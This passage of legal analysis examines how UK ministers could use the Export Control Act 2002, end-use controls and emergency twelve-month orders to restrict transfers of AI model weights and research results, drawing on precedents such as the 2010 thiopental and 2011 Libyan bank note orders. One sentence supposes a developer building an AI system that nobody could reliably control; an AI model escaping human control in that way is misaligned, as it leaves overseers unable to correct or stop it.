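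The strictest rules concern weapons of mass destruction. Under Article 4 of the Regulation, an exporter needs a licence for an unlisted item once the Secretary of State has informed it that the item may be intended, even in part, for use in connection with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or missiles that can deliver them. An exporter that knows of such a use must notify the government even if it has not been informed. Under the Order, someone who only has grounds for suspicion may not send the item until they have made reasonable enquiries and are satisfied that it will not be used in this way. The government's guidance, *End-use controls applying to WMD-related items including technical help*, interprets these rules broadly. It covers activity "potentially connected" to any aspect of a weapons programme, and warns that an exporter may need a licence even for discussions before a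 contract.

Article 4 also covers military use in countries under an arms embargo, but its definition of military use is dated and centres on manufacturing. The item must be for incorporation into a listed military product, for equipment used to develop, make or maintain such products, or for a factory that makes them. A model inside a missile's guidance system could meet this test, but one that helps headquarters officers summarise intelligence probably could not.

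Ministers closed much of that gap with *The Export Control (Amendment) Order 2022* (2022). It added Article 12A to the Export Control Order 2008, which applies when the Secretary of State has informed someone that an unlisted item may be intended for use by a "relevant entity". Baker McKenzie's *UK introduces changes to the Export Control Order 2008* (2022) explains that this includes military, paramilitary and police forces and security services. The control applies whatever the entity would use the item for, even administrative work. It covers electronic transfers of software and technology as well as goods.

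The change took effect on 19 May 2022. On the same day, the government added China, Hong Kong and Macau to the destinations that count as embargoed for these controls, according to Chamber International's *NTE 2022/17* (2022). Ministers can widen or narrow this group by moving countries between parts of Schedule 4 of the Order. The 2026 Regulations move Haiti into the embargoed group and the Central African Republic out of it.

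The government could therefore control a general-purpose model without a new order by sending a notice to one laboratory, if it was concerned about one of these end uses. Suppose Larkfield AI Limited plans to license its weights to a cloud company in Shanghai, and the government learns that the Chinese navy will be among the users. ECJU could inform Larkfield in writing, and Larkfield would then need a licence for the transfer. The American government also used a letter to a single company, Anthropic, in 2026.

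Ministers could not use the same power to stop Larkfield from sending its weights to Virginia because they feared automated AI research. The United States is not an embargoed destination, and speeding up AI research is not one of the uses in Article 4. Ministers could issue a notice only if they had reason to think that a prohibited user or weapons programme was behind the transfer. The same limits would apply if Larkfield sent a training method instead of weights.

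Article 4 depends on whether an item is or may be intended for a prohibited use, such as biological weapons. Ministers might point to tests showing that a model gives useful help with such weapons, but the model's ability to help is different from an intention to use it that way. The words "may be" and "in part" set a low bar when the customer is suspicious, but they help ministers much less when the only evidence is a test result and the only recipient is the laboratory's parent company.

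Public release would be a closer case. If Larkfield planned to post its weights online, anyone with an internet connection could get them, and a few of those people might well want a biological weapon. Ministers could say that the weights may be intended "in part" for that purpose. Larkfield would answer that the rule requires evidence about a real end use, since otherwise a letter could ban the publication of almost any powerful software. The University of Cambridge's *End Use Controls* notes that some of the military controls do not apply to software or technology in the public domain. That exemption would protect people who share a model after its release, but would be less help to a developer who had not yet released it.

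Article 8 of the original EU text would have suited ministers better, because it allowed a member state to prohibit or license the export of unlisted dual-use items for reasons of public security or human rights, even without a link to a particular weapon or army. The assimilated version no longer contains Article 8. Ministers can still act on wider grounds under the Act, but they have to make a control order. They cannot impose a licence requirement just by writing to Larkfield that its model threatens public security.

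*Export of technology*, another government guide, says that exporters can ask ECJU for advice about an end user, so a laboratory that is worried about a customer does not have to wait for a notice. This is useful when the customer is a foreign company or university, but less so when the same weights will serve millions of people, because neither the laboratory nor ECJU can check them all.

### Sanctions end-use controls

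A separate control began on 13 May 2026 to stop people evading sanctions by buying through another country. Akin's *UK Introduces Sanctions End‑Use Controls* (2026) describes it as a parallel to the older end-use controls. An exporter needs a licence if the government informs it that an item may go on from an unsanctioned country to a sanctioned destination. For example, the government could require a licence when a British firm sells industrial computers to a dealer who may resell them to Russia.

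The sanctions end-use control is poorly suited to model weights. *Sanctions end use controls guidance for businesses* limits it to goods and to technology related to the export of a good. A model supplied as part of a sanctioned machine might be covered, but a file sent on its own would be harder to include. The control also applies only to items that sanctions already restrict and that are not on the strategic control lists.

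The sanctions end-use controls are also limited to certain countries. Foot Anstey's *Sanctions end use controls come into effect from 13 May 2026* (2026) lists the regimes that received the new power, including those for Russia, Belarus, Iran and North Korea. China is not on the list. A notice about the Chinese armed forces would have to rely on the military end-use controls, and a notice about an ordinary Chinese competitor would have no basis under either set of controls.

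### Open licences and Northern Ireland

If ministers added model weights to the control list without excluding them from the open licence of June 2026, a laboratory could send them to more countries than the two older licences merged into it would have allowed. Squire Patton Boggs' *The UK’s new consolidated Dual-Use Open General Export Licence* (2026) reports that the new licence added South Korea, Singapore, Chile, Uruguay and the British Overseas Territories as destinations, and that ECJU expected it to save exporters more than 500 individual applications a year.

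An end-use notice would override the open licence in the cases it covered, because Article 9 of the Regulation bars an exporter from using a national general licence once the Secretary of State has informed it of a possible weapons or embargoed military use. These are the only grounds for a notice, so the licence would still permit a transfer to an American parent that was unrelated to such uses.

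The 2026 Regulations also abolish an earlier licence, General Export Authorisation 001, in Great Britain. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade plans to let existing users rely on it until 1 April 2027. Exporters in Northern Ireland will continue to use the EU's version, because dual-use exports from there follow different rules.

The EU's newer dual-use regulation, Regulation 2021/821, has applied in Northern Ireland since 9 September 2021, according to Chamber International's *Notice to exporters 2022/32* (2022). Its list is similar to the British one, but the two do not always change at the same time. In 2025, the EU's additions took effect in Northern Ireland on 15 November and the matching British changes on 16 December, so for a month the same chipmaking equipment could have a different legal status in Belfast than in Glasgow.

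A similar difference could leave a serious gap in a control on weights. In the 2024 Regulations, ministers changed the Order for the whole UK but changed Annex I only for England, Wales and Scotland. If they listed weights only in Annex I and the EU did not also list them, a laboratory might be able to move a file from London to Belfast, which is not an export, and then send it abroad from there under the EU list. To avoid this, ministers would have to put the control in the Order, as they did for quantum computers and advanced chips in 2024.

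## How quickly could ministers impose a new control, and on what grounds?

Ministers could bring a new control on model weights into force within two or three days of deciding to impose it, because the Act lets them make a control order first and answer to Parliament later. An order can stay in force indefinitely if it meets a test in section 5 of the Act. An order limited to twelve months doesn't have to meet that test, but it lapses unless both Houses vote for it. Ministers have made both kinds very quickly, so the choice between them depends mainly on whether the Act lists the government's reason for acting.

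### Grounds for a lasting order

Section 5 of the Export Control Act 2002 allows ministers to impose a lasting control if it gives effect to an international obligation or covers technology in a category listed in the Schedule to the Act.

The power to implement international obligations is of little use for AI until the UK accepts an obligation about models, and an informal understanding between governments might not be enough. In April 2002, the Lords debated an amendment that referred to the UK's obligations under treaties, international agreements and membership of international organisations. Lord Sainsbury, the minister, objected that this wording would miss some commitments, such as the Wassenaar Arrangement (Hansard, 2002). He was discussing the disclosure of information, not section 5, but a laboratory could quote him against ministers who relied on a Wassenaar decision alone.

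The Schedule offers a more promising ground, because it lets ministers control military technology whatever its consequences. This category is limited to technology "intended, designed or adapted" for military use. It would cover a version of a model that a laboratory had adapted for an army, but would not normally cover a general-purpose model.

Ministers can also control any technology whose transfer or use is "capable of having" one of the relevant consequences, which the Schedule lists in a table as entries A to E.

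| Entry | Harm | How an AI model might contribute |
|---|---|---|
| A | An adverse effect on the national security of the UK, its dependencies or a friendly state, or on the security of their armed forces | A hostile intelligence service uses the model to break into government networks |
| B | Damage to the peace, security or stability of a region or of a foreign country | One side in a civil war uses it to plan attacks |
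| C | Acts anywhere that facilitate the development, production or use of weapons of mass destruction | It solves a production problem for a nerve agent programme |
| D | Threats to international peace, breaches of the law of armed conflict, internal repression, breaches of human rights, or acts that facilitate them | A secret police force uses it to identify the writers of anonymous leaflets |
| E | Terrorism or serious crime anywhere in the world, or acts that facilitate it | A criminal gang uses it to write ransomware |

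Ministers originally wanted this table for more familiar goods. In March 2002 Lord Sainsbury gave the examples of non-military explosives, which terrorists might use, and equipment that torturers had used. But when Lord Redesdale asked about emerging technologies, Sainsbury replied that nobody could foresee them all and that the government needed the flexibility to control a new one quickly (Hansard, 2002). An order on AI would be a good example of that use.

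"Capable of having" is a low test. The harm can be "direct or indirect", and it doesn't have to be likely or intended. When making the order, the Secretary of State decides whether the technology meets the test, so the order does not become invalid if the danger later proves smaller than ministers thought.

The test also depends on the technology rather than the minister's motive. An early version of the Bill listed the purposes for which ministers could impose controls. By March 2002 it described the things they could control, and Lord Judd complained that the whole emphasis had changed. A business secretary who wants British companies to keep their lead in AI can therefore make a lasting order if the weights could harm national security, although a court might object if the security argument were only a pretext.

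Ministers apply the test to a "description" of technology, so they wouldn't have to prove that every file it covers is dangerous. But a broad description such as "the weights of any neural network" would include email spam filters, and a laboratory could reasonably question what threat those pose. A description based on a model's measured abilities, or on the computing power used to train it, would be easier to defend.

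### Three models and the Schedule

A bank could use a model that finds software flaws to repair its systems, and a criminal gang could use the same model to break into them. The gang's use would be enough to bring the model within the Schedule, because stealing money from a bank's customers is serious crime, under entry E. An attack on a defence ministry would damage national security, under entry A. Ministers don't have to weigh benefits against harms when deciding whether a technology falls within the Schedule, even though defenders may well benefit more than attackers. They could consider the benefits when deciding how wide to make the control and which licences to grant.

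A model that helps people build biological, chemical or nuclear weapons would come under entry C. A lasting order on such a model would avoid one of the main weaknesses of the end-use controls, because ministers could rely on test results showing that the model gives useful help, even if they did not suspect the recipient. If the model helps only with conventional weapons, ministers would need another entry, such as terrorism or regional stability.

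A model that automates AI research is harder to bring within the Schedule, because faster research is not one of the listed harms. Ministers would have to link it to a harm that is listed. They could argue that a hostile state with the weights might run thousands of copies as researchers, build much stronger models, and use them to attack British networks or improve its own weapons. Entry A would probably be enough despite this long chain of events, because the Schedule covers indirect consequences and each step only has to be possible.

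This reasoning could also support a control on transfers to an American parent company. If a type of technology is capable of harming national security, section 5 lets ministers control its transfer to every country, including allies. Their reason might be that a hostile state could steal the weights from a data centre in Virginia, or that the parent would use them to develop a system that nobody could reliably control. Experts disagree about how likely the second danger is, but ministers would only have to conclude that it was possible.

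Ministers could not make a lasting order just to protect jobs, tax revenue or a commercial lead, because the table does not mention the economy. They might argue that national security depends on a strong economy, but that argument would cover almost any valuable technology. Wanting to keep a model in Britain for testing would not be enough either, unless ministers could identify the harm they were worried about.

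The same test applies to research results. A method that makes training ten times cheaper could help a hostile state much as the weights could. An experiment log that only saves its reader a few failed runs has a much weaker connection to national security, so ministers would struggle to justify an order that treated the two alike.

### How fast a lasting order can take effect

A lasting order takes effect on the date written into it and stays in force without a vote unless either House annuls it. By convention, ministers lay such an order before Parliament 21 days before it takes effect, so that people have time to prepare. For example, they laid the *Export Control (Amendment) Order 2017* on 1 February and brought it into force on 22 February.

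Ministers can ignore the convention when they are in a hurry. On Friday 22 January 2010, the BBC programme Newsnight broadcast an investigation into the ADE651, a hand-held device that a British company marketed as a bomb detector in Iraq and Afghanistan. A laboratory had found that a key component resembled the technology shops use to prevent theft, according to AP's *UK bans export of bomb detection device*. Ministers made *The Export Control (Amendment) Order 2010* the following Monday, laid it before Parliament on Tuesday and brought it into force on Wednesday. The order banned exports to those two countries of "electro-statically powered" equipment for detecting explosives, without naming the device.

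This lasting order is also a useful precedent for AI, because ministers made it under section 2 as well as section 1. It stopped people from knowingly routing items on the UK's own dual-use list through a third country to a prohibited destination, and it covered electronic transfers of software and technology as well as goods. Ministers have therefore already tightened a control on intangible transfers within two days of making the order. They did something similar later that week with an order on Iran, made on 27 January and in force on the 29th. TSO's *The Export Control (Iran) (Amendment) Order 2010* (2010) lists sections 2 and 5 among the powers they used.

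Ministers can amend the Schedule under section 12 if it doesn't include the harm that worries them. For example, they could add an entry for the loss of human control over an AI system, and then make a lasting order on that ground. This would take longer, because both Houses must approve a draft before ministers can change the Schedule. The government originally proposed letting ministers change it first and seek approval afterwards. It dropped the proposal after a Lords committee objected, partly because ministers could use a twelve-month order in an emergency.

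### The twelve-month order

Under section 6(1), section 5 does not apply to a control order that states it will expire within 12 months of the day it is made. Ministers then need neither an international obligation nor a harm listed in the Schedule to impose a control. The Department for Business, Innovation and Skills' *Explanatory Memorandum to the Export Control (Amendment) (No. 2) Order 2011* (2011) describes this as a power to impose controls "for any purpose". The rest of the Act still applies, including the protection for scientific communication in section 8.

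A minister could therefore use a twelve-month order to control weights for economic reasons, or to gain time while officials worked out what a new model could do. Such an order would also suit a minister who had a good national security argument but didn't want the control to depend on it.

Nigel Griffiths, a trade minister, defended this power in a Commons committee in July 2001, as TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 3* (2001) records. He said it was for emergencies and he did not expect to need it. He found it difficult to give an example because, by definition, the government could not foresee the reason for using it. Vincent Cable, then a Liberal Democrat spokesman, called it "a potentially very large loophole" and moved an amendment to delete it. He argued that most MPs were patriotic and would approve a control quickly in a real emergency, so ministers had no need to act first. He later withdrew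 the amendment. Nine years later, when Cable was business secretary, his department made the earliest known order under the power.

Section 13 lets a twelve-month order take effect immediately, but the order ends after 40 days unless each House has passed a resolution approving it. The 40 days start on the day ministers make the order and include weekends. They exclude any time when Parliament is dissolved for an election or prorogued between sessions, or when either House is adjourned for more than four days.

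These exceptions can add a lot of time. Suppose ministers make an order on Larkfield's weights three days before a six-week summer recess. Three of the 40 days pass before the break, none during it, and 37 afterwards:

3 + 42 + 37 = 82 days

The order could therefore bind Larkfield for almost three months before it needed a vote, and another recess in the autumn would extend that period. A select committee had told the government that even 40 days was too long, but Griffiths refused to shorten the limit. Cable pointed out that an order designed to last less than 40 days would never need a vote.

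The control could stay in force for a time after a defeat in Parliament. Under section 13, an unapproved order lapses at the end of the 40 days, so if the Lords rejected it on the tenth day, it would continue for another 30. Ministers would be under heavy pressure to revoke it, but the Act doesn't require them to.

### Sodium thiopental, November 2010

Sodium thiopental is an anaesthetic that several American states used in executions. The United States had a shortage of it in 2010, and Arizona had apparently obtained some from Britain. On 28 October, lawyers for Edmund Zagorski, a death row prisoner in Tennessee, asked Cable to control exports of the drug to the United States.

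Cable refused, because he didn't want to delay a medicine that patients might need. He refused again on 12 November and added that an order was unlikely to prevent any execution. By then the prisoner's lawyers had gone to court. During the case, both sides consulted American lawyers and learned that nobody could lawfully import the drug into the United States for medical use. American doctors hardly used it. Hansard (2010) has the minister's full account in the Lords.

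This removed Cable's main objection. He changed his mind on Sunday 28 November, according to the Department for Business, Innovation and Skills' *Explanatory Memorandum to the Export Control (Amendment) (No. 3) Order 2010* (2010), although the minister in the Lords gave the date as the 29th. Dyer's *UK business secretary imposes restrictions on export of execution drug* (2010) called the change a U-turn. Ministers made the order and laid it before Parliament on Monday 29 November, and it came into force on Tuesday 30 November.

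The process took 33 days from the lawyers' request, only two of them after Cable's decision. For most of that time, the government didn't know whether there was any legitimate trade to protect. A similar problem could easily arise with AI if officials didn't know which weights and results a laboratory routinely sends abroad, or what would stop working if the transfers ended.

*The Export Control (Amendment) (No. 3) Order 2010* (2010) added an article to the Export Control Order 2008 that banned unlicensed exports of the drug to the United States, or to anywhere else if the exporter knew that the United States was the final destination. Ministers did not restrict other exports because hospitals in other countries still used the drug. Officials spoke to the main trade associations but had no time for a general consultation, and they had not finished the impact assessment when the order took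 effect.

The government wanted to express its moral opposition to the death penalty. It could perhaps have argued that executions were breaches of human rights under entry D, but section 6 meant it didn't have to. Ministers could likewise make a twelve-month order on AI for a reason that the Schedule doesn't mention.

### Libyan bank notes, February 2011

The government moved even faster three months later, during the uprising against Colonel Gaddafi. On Friday 25 February 2011, it learned that a commercial printer in the UK had a contract to produce bank notes for the Central Bank of Libya. The Libyans wanted urgent delivery of all the outstanding notes, worth nearly £900 million. Ministers feared that the regime would steal the money or use it to repress civilians.

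The printer had contacted the government because it had no contractual right to delay the shipment. Officials considered using the Proceeds of Crime Act or waiting for United Nations sanctions, but they didn't know when the sanctions would arrive or whether they would cover the central bank. Lord Green, the trade minister, explained in Hansard's *Export Control (Amendment) (No. 2) Order 2011* (2011) that they chose the Export Control Act as the quickest and most robust option. The unissued notes were not yet legal tender, but they were pieces of paper and therefore goods.

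Officials worked on the order through Friday night and into the weekend. Ministers made it on Sunday 27 February and brought it into force the same day. Parliament was not sitting, so the department wrote to the Speakers of both Houses to explain why the order had taken effect before Parliament received it. Ministers laid it before Parliament on the Monday.

The haste seems to have caused a drafting mistake. Ministers needed to ban the export of the notes and add the ban to article 41 of the Export Control Order 2008, which applies customs offences to breaches. *The Export Control (Amendment) Order 2011* (2011) puts the ban in paragraph (1) of a new article 4B, but it puts the instruction to amend article 41 in paragraph (2) of the same article, inside the quotation marks around the text to be inserted. Read literally, the order adds that instruction to article 4B and leaves article 41 unchanged.

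Ministers replaced the order on Wednesday 2 March. *The Export Control (Amendment) (No. 2) Order 2011*, which came into force at 7 p.m. that day, puts the instruction in its own paragraph, outside the new article. It also extends the ban to coins, because the government had discovered a contract with a second supplier, and changes "uncirculated" notes to "unissued" notes.

Lord Green mentioned only the coins when he explained the replacement order to the Lords. But the Department for Business, Innovation and Skills told Parliament's committee on statutory instruments that the order would also correct "some minor defective drafting". It didn't say what the defect was. The department most likely meant the misplaced instruction, although it may also have meant the word "uncirculated".

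The printer might still have been prosecuted if it had shipped the notes, despite the mistake. A court could have given effect to the misplaced instruction because its meaning was clear, and customs law already made it an offence to export prohibited goods. A similar mistake would be more serious in a control on electronic transfers. Under section 11, the Act counts as customs legislation only so far as it deals with export controls, so the general customs offences do not cover transfers. If ministers omitted or misplaced the offence in an order on uploading weights, the ban might carry no penalty.

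The government was also lucky that the printer cooperated and that nearly £900 million in bank notes takes time to load and ship. A laboratory could upload model weights on the Friday evening, while officials were still drafting.

### Scrutiny after the event

Peers gave these orders little scrutiny. The Lords committee debate on thiopental, on 20 December 2010, lasted 13 minutes. Lord Razzall supported the "somewhat bizarre order" and asked how much of the drug Britain had exported. The minister had no figures. Lord Young asked why the order called the drug thiopental sodium when everybody else called it sodium thiopental. On the Libyan banknotes, he asked how the order would affect the businesses involved, and Lord Green said it was too early to tell.

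These debates are a poor guide to how Parliament would treat an order on AI, because nobody in them defended the trade the government wanted to stop. Larkfield's employees, investors and customers would object to an AI order, and the American government might too. Ministers might also be unable to answer basic questions in public, such as what the model had done in tests. They could still expect most MPs to support a measure they described as urgent and necessary for national security, but they might have to work much harder for the votes.

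### Precedents for goods and for files

| Subject | Type of order | Made | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bomb detectors and indirect transfers | Lasting | 25 January 2010 | 27 January 2010 |
| Sodium thiopental | Twelve-month | 29 November 2010 | 30 November 2010 |
| Libyan bank notes | Twelve-month | 27 February 2011 | 27 February 2011 |
| Libyan bank notes and coins | Twelve-month | 2 March 2011 | 2 March 2011 |
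| Four execution drugs | Twelve-month | 14 April 2011 | 16 April 2011 |

The four known twelve-month orders all control goods and date from a period of less than five months. None is known since April 2011. None is known under section 2, the power over technology, so a twelve-month order on model weights would be new.

This is not a serious legal obstacle. Section 6(1) refers to "any controls", which plainly includes transfer controls, and the bomb detector order shows that ministers can change the rules for software and technology just as quickly as for goods. The greater difficulty is drafting the order, which would be risky to attempt for the first time over a weekend. Officials could describe Libyan bank notes in a few words, and everyone knew what they were. For model weights, they would need to define the weights, decide which copies and altered versions to include, and specify which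 of the four routes in section 2 the order covered.

Ministers could make a lasting order just as quickly, and it would not need a vote to stay in force, so they might prefer one if they were confident that a model fell within the Schedule. A twelve-month order would be safer if the link to a listed harm was doubtful, because a laboratory could not challenge it for failing section 5. Ministers could also start with a twelve-month order and use the time to gather evidence for a lasting one or to amend the Schedule.

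### Beyond the first year

The April 2011 order on execution drugs shows how a control can remain in force beyond its original time limit. Reprieve, a campaign group, had asked the government to extend controls to the other drugs that American states used in lethal injections. Mark Prisk, the business minister, consulted the industry and concluded that a control would not harm legitimate medical trade. In a letter to the European Commission on 12 April (Prisk, in *Export of Drugs to the United States*), he called for EU-wide action but said the UK had to act alone because of the urgency.

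*The Export Control (Amendment) (No. 3) Order 2011* revoked the thiopental order, which would have expired on 28 November 2011. Until 13 April 2012, it banned unlicensed exports to the United States of injectable products containing thiopental or any of the three other drugs. The control on thiopental could therefore last more than sixteen months, and ministers never had to rely on section 5.

The Lords did not debate the new order until 7 June, 54 days after ministers made it (Hansard, 2011). The order survived because Parliament had been away for part of that time, and those days don't count towards the time limit. Lord Young asked whether the government was really satisfied that trade in the drugs "appears to be negligible", but again nobody opposed the order.

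Ministers later made part of this control permanent. By then, EU rules had taken over control of thiopental and one of the other drugs, as the government explained in *New export control of Propofol announced*. *The Export Control (Amendment) Order 2012* (2012) therefore covered only pancuronium bromide and dropped potassium chloride. Ministers made the order under sections 1 and 5, presumably because they thought the drug's use in executions fell within entry D.

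Ministers left a weekend's gap between the two controls. The temporary one ended on Friday 13 April 2012, and the permanent one began on Monday 16 April, 21 days after ministers had laid the order. Nothing suggests that anyone exported the drug that weekend. But a similar gap in a control on model weights would let a laboratory lawfully send every file abroad, and the new order could not reverse the transfer. To prevent this, ministers would need to bring the replacement into force before the old order expired.

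The 2012 order had to satisfy section 5 because of a safeguard in section 6. Ministers can normally amend or re-enact an existing control without satisfying section 5, as long as they don't strengthen it, but section 6(3) excludes twelve-month orders from this rule. Ministers therefore cannot make a temporary control permanent just by copying it into a lasting order. If an AI control did not fit within the Schedule, they would have to amend the Schedule under section 12 or make another twelve-month order.

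The Act doesn't limit how many twelve-month orders ministers can make in succession, but both Houses must approve each one. Griffiths seems to have expected some renewals, since he told the committee that a control could continue past twelve months if Parliament approved it again. But the April 2011 order is a weak precedent for renewing the same control year after year, because it added three drugs and followed a fresh consultation. If ministers made a fifth identical order, a laboratory could argue that they were using an emergency power to avoid section 5 permanently. Parliament passed the Act partly to end the kind of arrangement that Scott had criticised.

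Ministers could also try to avoid the votes. The first Libyan order never needed one, because ministers replaced it after three days. On a literal reading of section 13, they could replace an order on model weights every 39 days, and the 40-day period would start again each time. A court would probably reject a series of replacements made only to avoid a vote in Parliament. It would have much less reason to object to a single replacement that corrected a drafting mistake or added a second laboratory.

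## Can ministers stop research results being shared or published?

Ministers can stop people from sharing or publishing research results, but only as far as is necessary. Section 8 of the *Export Control Act 2002* sets this limit for both twelve-month and lasting orders. A broad order on AI research would probably breach this limit, but a narrow order on one dangerous result probably would not if ministers had a serious security reason.

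### Three protected activities

Section 8 bars any control order whose effect would be "prohibiting or regulating" one of these activities:

- communicating information "in the ordinary course of scientific research"
- making information generally available to the public
- communicating information that is already generally available to the public

The exception is that an order may interfere with these freedoms if the interference is necessary, and "no more than is necessary".

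The word "regulating" extends the protection to mild controls. A rule requiring researchers to get a licence before emailing a result abroad regulates their communication even if ECJU grants every application, so ministers would have to justify the rule itself.

Only the first activity has to involve science. The other two cover anyone who publishes information or passes on what is already public, including a newspaper, or a company that posts model weights online.

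Section 8 applies to twelve-month orders because section 6(1) of the *Export Control Act 2002* disapplies only section 5. It provides that "Section 5 does not apply" to an order that expires within 12 months. Section 8 covers every "control order", which section 11 defines as an order under the main power in section 1, 2, 3 or 4. Ministers still use one of those powers to make a twelve-month order, which section 13 refers to as "a control order made by virtue of section 6(1)". A minister can therefore use a twelve-month order to control weights for economic reasons without regard to the Schedule, but must still comply with section 8.

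A minister who tried to use a control order to amend section 8 would very probably fail, even though section 7 lets these orders amend other legislation. An order that removed section 8's protection and then banned publication would still have the effect that the section forbids, and courts read powers to amend Acts narrowly.

The definition of "control order" leaves a gap, because section 8 doesn't cover orders made under section 2(5), a separate power that lets ministers supplement EU controls on technology. The Foundation for Information Policy Research (FIPR), a think tank that had campaigned for section 8, complained about this in 2003, when many of the controls on dual-use technology came from the EU. Since Brexit, section 2(5) has mattered only for EU rules that apply in Northern Ireland.

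A similar gap remains in Great Britain. Ministers update the main dual-use list under the assimilated EU Regulation, not sections 1 to 4 of the Act, so section 8 does not seem to apply. If the UK and its allies agreed to control model weights, ministers might therefore be able to list them without meeting section 8's necessity test.

### The campaign of 2002

The Export Control Bill originally had no protection for research. Ross Anderson, a Cambridge computer scientist who chaired FIPR, thought it would let ministers "review and suppress" scientific papers before publication. In *Problems with the Export Control Bill*, he gave an example from his laboratory, where two research students, one Russian and one Korean, used a controlled machine to modify computer chips. The university already needed approval to buy the machine. Under the Bill, he warned, the students might need licences to use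 it, and another each time they shared their programs for it with a foreigner. He also listed neural networks among the Cambridge research the controls would cover.

Universities UK, which represents vice-chancellors, lobbied for an amendment. The government said it was "ridiculous" to fear that universities would have to license foreign students, and promised to protect academic freedom in secondary legislation, according to Times Higher Education's *UUK speaks out against bill that 'curtails freedom'* (2002). Nicholas Bohm, the FIPR trustee who drafted the amendment, wanted the government to put "its good intentions into hard words in the act".

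The House of Lords agreed with the universities on 18 April 2002 and defeated the government by 150 votes to 108. The official record, UK Parliament's *Export Control Bill* (2002), lists 91 Conservatives, 31 crossbenchers, 28 Liberal Democrats and no Labour peers in the majority. The government's own, weaker clause required ministers only to have regard to the need to avoid certain unreasonable restrictions. Baroness Miller of Hendon, who led for the Conservatives, called it "only the lowest kind of whisper of a restriction".

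On 24 June the government used its majority in the Commons to remove the Lords' clause, arguing that it would create loopholes. The two sides then negotiated. According to Miller (Hansard, 2002), the first draft of a compromise allowed interference whenever the Secretary of State "is satisfied that it is necessary". She rejected it, and then at least four more drafts in six hours, because they all relied on the minister's opinion. She told the Lords that a minister who thinks the earth is flat does not make it flat. The Lords accepted the final text on 23 July and the Commons on 24 July, the day the Bill became law.

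Hansard (2002) prints the rejected clause beside the compromise, and they differ in ways that affect AI.

| | The Lords' clause | Section 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Research that it protects | "Academic teaching or research" | "Scientific research" |
| Orders that it limits | Those on transfers and technical assistance | All control orders |
| When ministers may interfere | For information linked to weapons of mass destruction, for military technology, or where a treaty, an EU directive or another Act allows it | Whenever the interference is necessary, and no more than necessary |

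The Lords' clause made exceptions only for weapons, military technology and existing legal duties, so ministers could not have banned a laboratory from publishing weights just because the model might automate AI research. Section 8 has no fixed list of exceptions, so ministers can act against a danger that nobody foresaw in 2002. However, section 8 is more useful to companies than the Lords' clause because it protects "scientific" research, not just "academic" research.

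The campaigners were delighted with the compromise. Anderson wrote that it "severely restricts" ministers, and Arthur (2002), in *Ministers drop plans to censor academics*, wrote in The Independent that ministers could interfere only where there was "an absolute necessity". Both slightly overstated the limits on ministers. The word "absolute" is not in the Act, and the campaigners had accepted a test that ministers would apply themselves in place of a list of things ministers could not do.

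### What ministers meant by "necessary"

Lord Sainsbury, the science minister, explained the test to the Lords, and Nigel Griffiths gave the Commons almost the same explanation the next day. Both described it as considering whether a proposed control is proportionate. The Secretary of State must first identify the reasons for the control and how it would affect the protected activities, then weigh those reasons against the freedom to communicate, taking account of all the relevant circumstances, including the UK's international commitments. The control must not interfere with that freedom more than the reasons require.

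If ministers wanted to keep one laboratory's training method from a hostile state, an order on all "information useful for training AI models" would clearly interfere more than necessary, because it would also cover textbooks, lecture slides and a doctoral student's emails to a supervisor on sabbatical in Paris. Ministers could get much the same benefit with less interference from an order on unpublished methods for training the largest models, especially if it exempted university research that posed no similar risk.

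The Act leaves the Secretary of State to decide whether a control is necessary, although Miller and Baroness Warwick, the chief executive of Universities UK, both described the test as objective. The difference is smaller than it sounds, because the minister must consider the matters listed in section 8(2) and have grounds for the conclusion, so a sincere belief is not enough. But a court would review the minister's decision and would not necessarily replace it with its own.

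Section 8 does not specify what the interference must be necessary for. A minister making a twelve-month order could therefore give an economic reason, such as protecting a British company's lead. But the weaker the reason, the less interference it can justify. A ban on publication would be much easier to justify if it prevented the spread of a nerve agent recipe than if it protected a company's profits.

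The minister judges necessity by the circumstances when the order is made. This could be awkward in AI research, where several groups often work on the same problem. A method that only one laboratory knows in March may appear in another group's conference paper in June. The order would remain valid, but ministers would find it difficult to defend keeping it, and they would have to apply the necessity test again before replacing it.

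The emergency orders of 2010 and 2011 controlled drugs and bank notes, which researchers do not normally exchange in their work, so they offer little guidance on restricting research results. For an order on training methods, officials would need to find out who was working on them, which foreign colleagues those people were in touch with, and what they were about to publish. That would be hard to do over a weekend, particularly if the government had to keep the reason for its questions secret.

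### The first test, in 2003

Ministers first had to apply section 8 to a major order in 2003. The order's opening words, reproduced in vLex's *Export of Goods, Transfer of Technology and Provision of Technical Assistance* (2003), state that the Secretary of State made it "having regard to the matters specified in section 8", but give no reasons why the controls were necessary.

Sainsbury had to explain this in the Lords on 16 December 2003, after Miller moved to annul the order and argued that it breached section 8. The debate (Hansard, 2003) was mainly about new controls on sharing unlisted technology for use in weapons of mass destruction, including sharing it within the UK. Sainsbury said the Secretary of State considered the controls necessary, and he emphasised how limited they were. They applied only if the sender knew about the weapons use or the government had warned of it, and they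 exempted information in the public domain.

Ministers would find it harder to justify an order on AI training methods. The harm would be less certain than the harm from a weapons programme, and most of the people the order restricted would have no reason to suspect their correspondents. Ministers could easily copy the exemption for public information from the 2003 order, but it would not help a researcher with an unpublished result.

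Peers also complained that academics did not know the rules they already had to follow. Miller thought that "very widespread ignorance" of the licensing requirements for electronic transfers had probably led to widespread breaches. Baroness Sharp of Guildford, a Liberal Democrat, had spent her weekend reading the new order and did not understand it much better afterwards. Warwick found the order and its draft guidance "hopelessly opaque".

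Even the campaign's experts struggled to tell what would be an offence. In its response to the government's consultation, FIPR described how Anderson and Bohm spent two hours trying to work out whether emailing encryption software to the United States would be one. They decided that it would, but changed their minds the next day.

An unclear rule can delay a paper even if the researcher eventually wins. Lord May, a former government chief scientific adviser, told the Lords about US court cases over attempts to stop mathematicians presenting their work, which he had dealt with as a research administrator at Princeton in the late 1970s and early 1980s. He said they all ended happily, but only after "much fuss and bother".

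Sainsbury promised to write guidance with academics and to consult them when the government reviewed the controls. Miller was not completely satisfied, but she withdrew her motion.

### The rules for researchers today

Academics still have no general exemption, and a researcher needs a licence from ECJU in the same circumstances as a company. Global Sanctions, a website that tracks trade restrictions, includes "certain types of academic research" in its summary of what UK export controls cover. Exporters can use the government's online Goods Checker to find out whether an item is listed, and a similar tool to find an open licence. Sharing a new way to train language models would usually need no licence today, unless the government had given notice of a concern about the recipient.

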